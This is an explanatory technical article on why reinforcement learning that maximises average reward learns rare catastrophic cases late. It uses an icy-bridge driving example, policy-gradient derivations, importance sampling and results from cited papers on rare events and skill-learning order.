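# Why training for average reward learns rare catastrophic cases last, and how to tell whether it has learned them

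## Expected return and rare catastrophic cases

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes its behaviour so that the score rises on average. Engineers have applied it to video games, the board game Go, robots, dialogue systems and self-driving cars. The average is a sensible target for most of this work, but a program can bring its average close to the maximum by handling common situations well and still do something disastrous in a situation that comes up once in a hundred thousand runs. It will often learn to handle that situation last, if at all. Several causes can produce this delay.

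### The average as a target

The program is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment (for a driving agent, its speed, its position and the look of the road), picks an *action* such as braking or steering, and receives a *reward*, a single number. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. An *episode* is one run of this cycle from start to finish, such as one trip. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it usually assigns probabilities to the actions, such as an 80% chance of braking and a 20% chance of holding speed.

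The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ at every step, but for episodes of a known, fixed length $\gamma$ can equal 1, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and the return is then a plain sum. Returns differ from one episode to the next, partly because the environment is random and partly because the policy is. *Expected return* is the average over all possible episodes, each counted in proportion to its probability:

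$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau} p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is one possible episode, $p_\pi(\tau)$ is its probability when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $G(\tau)$ is its return.

Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two policies can earn the same mean reward but have very different chances of producing a rare, excellent result. They focus on rare successes, but the same arithmetic applies to rare disasters.

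Policy gradient methods raise $J$ through many small changes to the network's weights, written $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla J$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which $J$ would rise if that weight went up slightly. Computing it looks hopeless at first, because $J$ depends on the environment and the agent does not know how the environment works. A short calculation gets around this. The probability of an episode is a product of terms, some belonging to the policy and some to the environment:

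$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ then removes every environment term, since $\theta$ does not appear in any of them. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the result is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

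This is itself an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it by running some episodes and averaging the results. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of this kind, does so one episode at a time. After each episode, it adjusts the weights slightly to make the actions taken more likely if the return was good and less likely if it was bad.

"Good" usually means better than a baseline, such as the typical return. The algorithm subtracts the baseline from each return, which makes its estimates less noisy without changing their average. With a baseline of 100, an episode that returns 110 pushes up the probability of its actions with a weight of 10, and an episode that returns 95 pushes the probability of its actions down with a weight of 5. A training run consists of thousands or millions of these updates. The formula averages over episodes that the current policy generates, so REINFORCE has to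 collect new episodes after each change to the policy. Researchers call this *on-policy training*.

The same gradient has a second form, organised by states, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, take as their starting point:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

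Here $d^{\pi}$ is the *visitation distribution*, which measures how often the policy reaches each state (with later visits discounted), and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. A state's effect on the weight update therefore depends on how often the agent reaches it and how much the choice of action matters there. A state that the policy never reaches has no effect, however terrible the agent's behaviour there would be.

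### Frequency, stake and the source of the danger

Two numbers describe a dangerous situation. Its frequency $p$ is the chance that an episode contains it, and its *stake* $L$ is the loss from mishandling it once. A *rare catastrophic case* has a very small $p$ and a very large $L$. Their product, $pL$, is the case's *expected loss share*, the amount that mishandling it takes off the average. If episodes return $R$ on average when nothing goes wrong, and the agent mishandles the case every time, then

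$$J=(1-p)\,R+p\,(R-L)=R-pL$$

Some earlier work defines rare events by the product of their frequency and stake. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) counts a set of states as rare events only if together they have a large effect on the policy's value, and it explicitly excludes infrequent events without such an effect. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) likewise defines "significant rare events" as improbable conditions with returns so large, positive or negative, that they noticeably change the expected return. This restriction is reasonable when the goal is to get the average right, but it leaves out clearly catastrophic dangers that are too infrequent to move the average much. An agent that maximises the average has the least reason to learn these cases, so frequency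 and stake need to be considered separately.

It also matters where the danger comes from. Some dangers the environment imposes whatever the agent does. Frank and colleagues give the examples of a gust of wind that rolls over a robot on rough ground and a link that fails in a computer network. Their model makes the independence exact. From state $s$, the next state $s'$ follows

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,f(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,g(s'\mid s)$$

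With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the world behaves normally and the next state depends on the action $a$ through $f$. With small probability $\varepsilon$, the rare event occurs and the next state comes from $g$, regardless of $a$.

The agent cannot make an imposed event less frequent, but it can often reduce the harm. In one experiment by Frank and colleagues, an agent builds a telecommunications network between ten North American cities, and each link goes down about once in four years. The agent's simple policy starts with a tree, a layout with no spare routes, so any single failure cuts off some cities and incurs heavy penalties for undelivered traffic. Redundant links would let traffic go around a failed link, though they would not prevent the failure.

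The agent brings other dangers on itself. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes "avoidable catastrophes", states that a good policy should visit rarely or never, and "danger states", from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. A parked car cannot be underwater one second later; in these cases, the agent's own sequence of actions takes it there. A driving agent leaves the road less often as it becomes more skilled. The frequency $p$ of a self-caused danger thus falls as the policy improves, and with on-policy training the supply of examples falls with it. For an imposed danger, $p$ stays the same throughout training.

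Real cases can mix the two. When a car reaches an icy stretch of road at 90 kilometres an hour, the ice is due to the weather and the speed is due to the driver.

### The icy bridge

For example, a driving agent might make one trip per episode. Ordinary trips return about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so most return between 80 and 120. In 1 episode in 100,000, the route crosses an icy bridge, where the agent always crashes. The agent's driving does not affect the weather or the route, so it cannot avoid the icy bridge, but it could learn to cross it safely.

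The example has two versions, which differ only in the penalty for a crash. In the first, the penalty is 10,000, as much as the agent's total reward from a hundred ordinary trips. In the second, it is 100,000,000, as much as the reward from a million ordinary trips.

| | Smaller stake | Larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the icy bridge | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss from one crash | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
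| Return of a trip with a crash | about −9,900 | about −99,999,900 |
| Expected loss share | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| True average return | 99.9 | −900 |
| Average over trips without the bridge | about 100 | about 100 |

With the smaller stake, crashes lower the true average by 0.1, which is a hundredth of the ordinary variation between trips. With the larger stake, they lower it by 1,000, so the agent's true average is far below zero even though 99,999 trips in 100,000 go well.

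The example separates two questions. The first is whether preventing crashes raises the average return. Suppose that driving a little slower all winter would prevent every crash but reduce the reward by 0.2 per trip. With the smaller stake, this precaution lowers the average from 99.9 to 99.8, so a perfect maximiser of expected return would reject it and keep crashing, however much data it had. With the larger stake, the same precaution raises the average from −900 to 99.8. Whoever writes the reward settles this question, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the number that stands for a crash. The second question is when the agent learns to prevent crashes. Even if prevention required no sacrifice of reward, the agent might learn it last if crashes accounted for only a small share of the average.

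The other question is whether the samples contain the case, which does not depend on the stakes. A batch of 1,000 trips has about a 1% chance of including the icy bridge. In the other 99% of batches, the data look the same in both versions, so an agent cannot use them to tell which version it is in. The exact gradient in the second version contains an enormous term for the bridge, but the agent uses an estimate based on the batch, and that estimate usually lacks the term. Learning can therefore be slow even when the stakes are high. Researchers working on self-driving cars call this difficulty the "curse of rarity". *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) explains that most of the available data carry little information about the events of interest, and that the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events become rarer.

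### Changing what the samples contain

Training data need not arrive in the proportions that chance and the current policy supply. Two standard techniques alter them.

A *replay buffer* stores the agent's past steps, each recorded as the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. The agent trains on random draws from the buffer, so it can learn from one event many times. This suits *off-policy* methods, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy, including an older version of the agent's own. The buffer usually has a limited size, and new entries replace the oldest. A buffer that holds the latest 10,000 trips has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing an icy bridge. Lipton and colleagues warn that once the catastrophic episodes have left the buffer, training no longer discourages the agent from repeating them.

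*Importance sampling* draws rare cases more often than they occur and then reweights them so that the estimate stays correct. Each sample counts with the weight

$$w=\frac{\text{true probability}}{\text{probability in the sample}}$$

The method needs some control over the sampling, so Frank and colleagues assume that they can set the rate of the rare event in a simulator and that they know its true rate. In the network experiment, their algorithm settled on making each link fail about once every 54 simulated days, compared with a natural rate of once every 1,460 days. Others use the same ratio to correct for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being trained. For that use, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the data-collecting policy must have had some chance of taking every action, and that very large or very small ratios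 can make the gradients explode or vanish.

In the icy bridge example with the smaller stake, suppose a simulator puts ice on the route in half of all trips. Out of 1,000 trips, 500 end in a crash and return −9,900, while the other 500 return 100. The plain average is −4,900, which is far too low as an estimate of the agent's average return on real roads. To correct it, we weight each trip by its real probability divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002 for a crash and 0.99999 / 0.5 = 1.99998 for an ordinary trip. The crashes then contribute 500 × 0.00002 × (−9,900) = −99 and the ordinary trips 500 × 1.99998 × 100 = 99,999. Dividing their sum, 99,900, by 1,000 trips gives the true average of 99.9.

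The agent now has 500 crashes to learn from, but it would still gain only 0.1 per trip by learning from them. With the larger stake, the same 1,000 simulated trips give −900. Ordinary driving would provide no evidence of this figure until the agent met its first icy bridge, which would take 100,000 trips on average.

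## How frequency and stakes set the order of learning

Having to wait for icy bridges is enough to make an agent learn about them slowly. But some of the delay would remain even if every update used the exact gradient of the agent's average return, computed over all possible trips, including those with icy bridges. The order in which the agent learned its skills would then depend on how much each one contributed to that gradient.

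### The pull of a single case

In the state-by-state form of the policy gradient, the visitation distribution $d^{\pi}(s)$ multiplies each state's contribution. The effect is easiest to see in a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate number $\theta_{s,a}$ for every action in every state, so changing the policy in one state leaves it unchanged everywhere else. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities: it exponentiates them and divides each result by the total for that state. For this policy, Agarwal and colleagues derive

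$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *advantage*, the extra return the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of behaving as it usually does there. Agarwal and colleagues note that visiting a state rarely works like lowering the learning rate for that state. If the agent reaches one state a thousandth as often as another, and the two are otherwise alike, its behaviour in the rarer state changes a thousandth as fast.

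On the icy bridge, suppose the agent makes a single decision. Braking gently gets it across, and braking hard ends in a crash. Let $q$ be the probability that it brakes hard, so that the bridge takes $pLq$ off the average return. If one number $\theta$ controls the decision, with $q=1/(1+e^{\theta})$, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=pL\;q(1-q)$$

The strength of a case's effect on the policy during training is its expected loss share $pL$ times a factor that depends only on the agent's current behaviour. Frequency $p$ and stake $L$ enter only through their product, so making a case ten times rarer and its loss ten times larger leaves the effect unchanged.

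Now give the agent a second skill to learn, merging into heavy traffic. It needs this skill in 1 trip in 10 and loses 5 points whenever it gets it wrong, which makes the expected loss share 0.5. If the agent starts out mishandling a case half the time, the number of updates $t$ needed to reach a lower error rate $q$, at learning rate $\eta$, is given approximately by

$$\eta\,pL\,t\approx\frac{1-q}{q}-\frac{q}{1-q}+2\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

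For an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is about 108. With a learning rate of 1, this gives:

| | Frequency | Stake | Expected loss share | Updates to reach 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.5 | about 215 |
| Icy bridge, smaller stake | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 1,080 |
| Icy bridge, larger stake | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The agent learns to merge before it learns to cross the bridge if the stake is below 50,000, which is the reward from 500 ordinary trips. Above that, it learns to cross the bridge first.

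Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove a general version of this ranking. Late in training, the probability of a wrong action $a$ in state $s$ approaches

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)\approx\frac{1}{\eta\,t\,|\mathcal A|\,w(s)\,\delta_{s,a}}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $w(s)$ is the state's share of visits, and $\delta_{s,a}$ is the return the agent loses by taking $a$ instead of the best action. The result holds for tabular softmax policies trained on exact gradients, provided that episodes can start in any state and that each state has a single best action.

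An error lowers the average reward by its probability in a given state, multiplied by the state's frequency and the stake. When we substitute the formula for that probability, the frequency and stake cancel, so every state contributes equally to the remaining shortfall, however rare or dangerous it is. But the failure rates remain unequal. With the smaller stake, an agent late in training would still crash on an icy bridge five times as often, per encounter, as it would botch a merge.

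Learning also depends on the factor $q(1-q)$, which is largest when the agent is undecided and close to zero when it almost always does the same thing, even if that thing is wrong. If ordinary driving has given the agent a habit of braking hard, so that it starts out crashing on 99.9% of icy bridges, it needs about 11,200 updates at the smaller stake instead of 1,080. At the larger stake it still needs only three. Agarwal and colleagues make the general point that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero.

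### What a small gradient can hide

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, identified this weighting as the fundamental problem with policy gradients. They wrote that average return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", although the agent may need that improvement to come close to the best possible return. So when the gradient is small, the policy may be nearly optimal, or it may perform badly in states it rarely reaches.

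They bounded the shortfall that a small gradient can conceal. Agarwal and colleagues call the central quantity in such bounds the *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

$$D=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states during training, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states on which we judge the policy. The numerator is how often an optimal policy $\pi^*$ reaches state $s$ when it starts from $\rho$. The coefficient is large when an optimal policy spends much of its time in a state where training seldom starts. For a policy that stores its action probabilities directly in a table, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

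$$J_\rho(\pi^*)-J_\rho(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_\pi J_\mu(\pi)$$

The left-hand side is the policy's shortfall, and the last factor is the largest improvement the gradient indicates in any direction. For a given gradient, a coefficient of 100,000 allows a shortfall 100,000 times as large as a coefficient of 1. For the simplest algorithm they analyse, the number of updates that guarantees a good policy grows with the square of $D$.

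The coefficient $D$ for the icy bridge depends on which trips we use to judge the agent. Suppose each trip is a single decision, and 1 training trip in 100,000 includes the bridge. If we judge the agent on the same mixture of trips, $D$ is 1, because even a perfect driver meets the bridge no more often than that. The guarantee is then as strong as possible, but it applies to the average reward. At the smaller stake, a policy can crash on every icy bridge and still be within 0.1 of the best average. If we judge the agent only on trips that start on the bridge, $D$ is 100,000.

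Gradients can be as uninformative as these worst-case bounds allow. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward at the far end, and a policy that gives the action leading there a probability below one quarter in every state. They prove that the exact gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ once the chain is long enough. For $H=1{,}000$ it is below $10^{-119}$, although the policy's return is at least 125 below the optimum. Single-precision arithmetic would round this gradient to zero. The gradient is so small because the policy hardly ever reaches the rewarded state, and the same cause applies when the rare state is a disaster.

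A different algorithm can remove the weighting without changing the objective. The *natural policy gradient* rescales the gradient using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. For a tabular softmax policy, Agarwal and colleagues show that the visitation distribution cancels out, and each update simply adds

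$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

to $\theta_{s,a}$. Frequency no longer matters. An undecided agent would then learn the icy bridge before merging even at the smaller stake, because the advantage of braking gently is in the thousands and the advantage of merging well is a few points. So the delay comes partly from the way ordinary gradient ascent climbs towards a high average. The cancellation does require a separate parameter for every action in every state and an exact advantage for each, including states the agent has never visited. A neural network has neither.

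### How the optimiser changes the delay

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, and its *optimiser*, the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update, affects how late it learns a rare skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares three optimisers in supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Sign-based descent (SignGD) uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam, a popular optimiser, scales each weight's step using running averages of its recent gradients.

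Liu and colleagues used a deliberately simple model with 1,000 parameters, in which each skill corresponds to one direction. Moving the parameters along that direction improves the skill, and the total loss weights each skill's error by its frequency. They trained the model on two skills at right angles to each other, setting the frequency of the rarer one to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Under SGD, the time to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as one over its frequency. Under SignGD, it settled at about twice the learning time of the common skill as the imbalance grew. Under Adam, the delay grew with rarity, but more slowly than under SGD.

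The constant delay arises because SignGD takes the sign of the combined gradient. While the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes almost no progress. Once the common skill is learned, its gradient shrinks, the rare skill's gradient determines the signs, and the weights move at full speed again. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a real two-layer network trained with Adam on two logical tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task began to improve rapidly only after the network had learned the common one, but it took about twice as long to learn, not ten times.

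They summarise the process in what they call the *Resource model*:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta_{\text{eff}}\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}$$

Here $u_i$ is the fraction of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, and it falls from 1 to 0. The skill's frequency or importance weight is $p_i$, $\eta_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective learning rate, and $N_0$ represents wasted effort, such as the effect of noise. How fast the network learns a skill thus depends on that skill's share of the total gradient.

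Since $p_i$ can be an importance weight, we can put expected loss shares in its place. The model implies that any two skills satisfy

$$u_i=u_j^{\,p_i/p_j}$$

With the smaller stake, the network has learned 60% of the bridge skill by the time it has learned 99% of merging, since the fraction left to learn is $0.01^{0.1/0.5}\approx0.40$. If the penalty for a crash were only 5 points, the same as for a bad merge, the network would have learned about 0.05% of the bridge skill by then. With the larger stake, it would learn 99% of the bridge skill before it had learned 1% of merging.

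The model also shows when the delay should stop being constant. After the network has learned the common skills, a rare skill advances at a speed proportional to $p_iu_i/(p_iu_i+N_0)$. If $N_0$ is far smaller than $p_i$, this is close to full speed, however rare the skill is. If $N_0$ is far larger, the speed is proportional to the skill's weight $p_i$, and the delay again grows as $1/p_i$. Liu and colleagues find that noisier gradients and smaller batches raise $N_0$, and so can a higher learning rate. For a skill with a weight of 1 in 100,000, even a very small $N_0$ is enough to bring back the long delay.

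### Competition for space in the network

A network too small to learn every skill may never learn the rare ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using a mixture of 32 supervised tasks. Each task requires the network to represent certain *features* (here, directions in the input), and some features reduce the task's error more than others. The network can represent only $N$ features across all the tasks.

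For feature $j$ of task $k$, Huang and colleagues define the *utility*

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the task's frequency and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's strength, the amount of error it removes from that task. (This $u$ is unrelated to the unlearned fraction in the Resource model.) Because the features do not overlap, the loss of the best network is the sum of the utilities of all the features it leaves out. Their theorem follows: the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. Utility plays the same role as expected loss share, with strength in place of stake. A network with room for either merging or the icy bridge would keep merging at the smaller stake and the bridge at the larger.

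Huang and colleagues' theorem "Features are Learned in Order of Utility" proves which features the best network contains at the end of training. It doesn't prove the order in which the network learns them, but they expect that order to follow utility too, citing earlier work on how networks move from one temporary solution to the next. In their experiments, the final loss on each task closely matched the prediction. Networks too narrow for the rare tasks had still not learned them after a million steps, ten times the standard training length.

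Frequency alone predicted the order of learning poorly when the tasks differed in complexity. In one set of runs, Huang and colleagues made the rarer tasks depend on more features. The networks learned a fairly strong feature of the rarest task before weaker features of more common ones, as the utilities predicted.

A second experiment tested whether networks forget a rare task between encounters. The researchers withheld the task for a fixed number of steps, up to 1,280, and then presented many examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency was the same whatever the gap. Narrow networks learned some of the task at each encounter and lost nearly all of it before the next. Wider networks kept part of each gain and built on it. Networks of every width retained less of the task at the end of training when the gaps were longer, but the drop was much steeper in narrow networks.

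Their simplest model of this forgetting has one neuron and two unrelated tasks. If the neuron has moved slightly towards the rare task, by an angle $\theta_0$, then after $G$ updates on the common task the remaining angle is about

$$\theta_G\approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

After 1,280 updates on common tasks at a learning rate of 0.001, about 8% of the gain on the rare task remains. A wider network forgets less because it has enough neurons to finish learning the common tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the common tasks shrinks as the network's error on them falls, so these tasks overwrite less of what the network has learned about the rare one.

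They then repeated the test in language models. They trained models from the open OLMo family, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text, into which they inserted two artificial tasks that ordinary writing is unlikely to contain. In the first, each of 100 words had a hidden number, and the model had to learn whether the first word in a pair had a lower number than the second. In the second, words again stood for hidden numbers, and the model had to learn to add them, with sums wrapping around at 100. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

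Each model learned the comparison task sooner when the task appeared more often, and larger models learned it at frequencies where smaller ones failed. The models also correctly answered pairs that were absent from the training data, so they had learned the hidden order and not just memorised examples. At higher frequencies, models of different sizes did roughly equally well on the task once they had reached the same skill on ordinary text. At about one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. Bunching the examples into rarer, larger groups again made learning worse, even at the same overall frequency.

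Huang and colleagues also looked for interference directly. In the neurons most important for the comparison task, they measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the task's direction, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely from batch to batch, and below 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the small model, then, learning from ordinary text kept disturbing the weights the rare task needed.

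Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for facts in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They trained language models on information about people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Even after sufficient training, each model failed on facts below a certain frequency, and this threshold was lower for larger models.

### How far the supervised results carry over

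The neural-network experiments above all use supervised learning, so they don't test the ranking in networks trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' result for reinforcement learning ranks errors by the same kind of product, but it covers only tabular policies. It is reasonable to expect neural policies to learn in a similar order, though the size of the delays is less certain.

Supervised experiments will tend to understate the delay for an agent with a bad habit, because a supervised example contains the right answer. A single picture of an icy bridge labelled "brake gently" would push the network towards gentle braking even if it had always braked hard. A reinforcement learning agent observes only the rewards for the actions it takes, which is why the factor $q(1-q)$ slows it down when it has a bad habit.

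The frequencies may also change as the agent learns. Huang and colleagues fix them in advance, which suits a danger imposed from outside, such as the weather. But when the agent brings a danger on itself, the frequencies depend on its policy. In a two-state example by Kakade and Langford, learning in one state cut visits to the other from one in five to as few as one in ten million.

Forgetting between encounters probably carries over most directly, because it requires only shared weights and long gaps. But the gaps in these experiments were modest, and Huang and colleagues caution that extreme frequencies might produce different behaviour.

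### When the rare case does not come last

Under this ranking, a rare case is learned early only if its stake is large enough to outweigh its rarity. At the larger stake, the icy bridge's share of the expected loss is 2,000 times that of merging, and an agent with the exact gradient learns to handle the bridge almost at once. This requires a reward that includes the full harm of a crash, as well as the exact gradient, which a real agent can only estimate.

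A rare case can also benefit from its resemblance to common ones. Liu and colleagues extend the Resource model to skills that overlap:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta_{\text{eff}}\,\frac{\sum_k C_{ik}\,p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0}$$

The number $C_{ik}$ measures how much progress on skill $k$ also improves skill $i$. It is 1 for a skill's effect on itself and 0 for unrelated skills. Suppose driving on slippery roads in general has an expected loss share of 1 and an overlap of 0.5 with the icy bridge. Its initial contribution to the bridge skill is 0.5, five times the bridge's own 0.1, so at first the agent gets better at crossing icy bridges mostly by driving on wet leaves and slush. This contribution ends once the agent has mastered slippery roads, and on its own it would bring the bridge skill only halfway to mastery.

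Overlap can also be negative. If hard braking is right on dry roads and wrong on ice, the agent's handling of the bridge may get worse as its ordinary driving improves. Liu and colleagues observed this kind of harm in models with more skills to learn than parameters, which performed worse than random guessing on some skills. An agent will therefore probably learn a rare case later than its share of the expected loss suggests if the case looks ordinary but needs the opposite response.

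The remaining exception is an agent that can handle the rare case before reinforcement learning begins. The Resource model starts every skill at zero, but many agents start with a network already trained on other data, which is called *pretraining*. For example, a driving agent might first learn to imitate human drivers, some of them recorded in winter. If it already brakes gently on ice, reinforcement learning doesn't have to teach it that skill, so there is no delay.

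By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning would do little to preserve that ability. Suppose the pretrained agent crashes on 1% of icy bridges. At the smaller stake, the pull towards gentle braking is $0.1\times0.01\times0.99$, or about 0.001. If the agent still gets merging wrong half the time, the pull from merging is 0.125, more than 100 times as strong. Where the two skills share weights and conflict, the agent could lose its ability to cross the bridge while its average return goes up.

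## Why scarce samples delay learning even when the stakes are high

With the exact gradient and the larger stake, the driving agent learns to cross the icy bridge in a single update. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from the trips it has made, and only about 1% of batches of 1,000 trips include an icy bridge ($1-(1-0.00001)^{1000}\approx 0.00995$). If it updates after every batch, it meets its first icy bridge after about 100 updates on average. The wait varies widely and doesn't depend on the penalty for a crash. The first 100 batches have a 37% chance of including no icy bridge, and the first 300 have a 5% chance. An agent that learns to merge in 215 updates has a 12% chance of finishing before it sees an icy bridge.

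### Why the stake cancels out

Suppose that each trip over the bridge adds an amount $L$ to the gradient estimate and that every other trip adds nothing. (The true amount is $L$ times a factor that depends on the policy, but that factor cancels too.) The average contribution per trip is $pL$. Its variance is $p(1-p)L^2$, so its standard deviation is about $L\sqrt p$. Averaging over $N$ trips leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt N$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

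$$\frac{pL}{L\sqrt{p/N}}=\sqrt{Np}$$

The stake $L$ cancels out because a penalty ten times as large makes both the signal and the noise ten times larger. The agent needs $1/p$ trips, or 100,000, for the signal to equal the noise, and 10 million for an estimate that is typically within 10% of the truth. A single batch of 1,000 trips has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1.

In a network that uses the same weights for many skills, ordinary trips add noise too. If each trip's contribution is proportional to its return, and ordinary returns have standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of trips needed for a ratio of 1 becomes

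$$N\approx\frac1p+\frac{\sigma^2}{(pL)^2}$$

The first term is the wait for the rare case, and the second is the extra data needed to detect its effect amid ordinary variation. A larger stake reduces only the second term. With an ordinary standard deviation of 10, a stake of 1,000 requires 1.1 million trips and a stake of 10,000 requires 110,000. A stake of 100,000,000 still requires 100,000.

Frank and colleagues tested learning in environments where a rare event supplied most of the average reward. Each randomly generated environment had ten ordinary states and one rare-event state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 at each step. An ordinary step earned about 1 and the rare event earned about 10,000. They estimated the expected return of a fixed policy with their importance sampling algorithm and with temporal-difference learning, a standard method that revises its estimate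 for a state after each step. They gave temporal-difference learning 2,300 steps for every step they gave importance sampling, enough for a 90% chance that the event would occur at least once. Over 70 runs, temporal-difference learning still produced less accurate estimates than importance sampling.

That experiment tested only return estimation. *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2016) tested policy learning on a simulated robot arm and three versions of a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In all four tests, an ordinary policy gradient method incurred larger penalties than a version that learned which rare conditions to oversample.

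### What the "curse of rarity" argument adds

In the 2024 version of *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature Communications*, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng state their argument about self-driving cars mathematically. They compare two estimates of a gradient computed from the same randomly drawn data. The first averages the contributions of all the samples. The second sets the contribution of every normal sample to zero and keeps only those of the safety-critical ones.

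Their theorem makes two assumptions. Normal data must contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so that both estimates have the same mean. The squared gradient must also be as large, on average, for normal data as for critical data. Then

$$\frac{\text{variance using all samples}}{\text{variance using critical samples only}}\;\ge\;10^{\,r},\qquad r=-\log_{10}p$$

Liu and Feng call $r$ the rarity of the critical events and say the variance grows exponentially with it. Because $r$ is a logarithm, $10^r$ is $1/p$. For the icy bridge, $r$ is 5 and the ratio is at least 100,000.

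This $1/p$ comes from a different source than the one in the signal-to-noise calculation. If bridge trips and ordinary trips have gradients of the same size, then $L=\sigma$, and the formula for $N$ gives $1/p+1/p^2$, or about 10 billion trips. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero removes the second term, leaving $1/p$, or 100,000 trips. The number can't go lower because the agent still meets bridges only at their natural frequency.

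For a catastrophic case, the second assumption is unrealistic, since a crash produces a much larger gradient than an ordinary trip. Removing the ordinary noise then reduces the variance by a factor of

$$1+\frac{\sigma^2}{pL^2}$$

which is 1.1 at the smaller stake and exceeds 1 by only a billionth at the larger one. Liu and Feng say that they chose the assumptions to keep the theory clean, and that the second should hold approximately early in training, when the network's weights are still random. But random weights do not make the penalties equal, and in reinforcement learning the penalty multiplies the gradient. The first assumption also fits their own example, training simulated traffic to provoke dangerous situations, better than it fits learning to drive. Ordinary trips do teach an agent to merge.

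The theorem explains how ordinary noise can hide a rare case with a modest stake, but it adds almost nothing to the derivation when the stake is very large. It also leaves out variety. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous situations differ in weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users. If the icy bridge came in ten forms that each needed a different response, each form would be ten times rarer, and the agent would need a million trips on average to meet any particular one. Liu and Feng report that in visual recognition for self-driving cars, common objects often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand.

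### When the crash finally arrives

A crash in a batch of 1,000 trips adds $L/1000$ to the average gradient, which is 10 at the smaller stake and 100,000 at the larger. Either way, this is 100 times the bridge's long-run average contribution, which makes up for the roughly 99 batches in which it contributes nothing.

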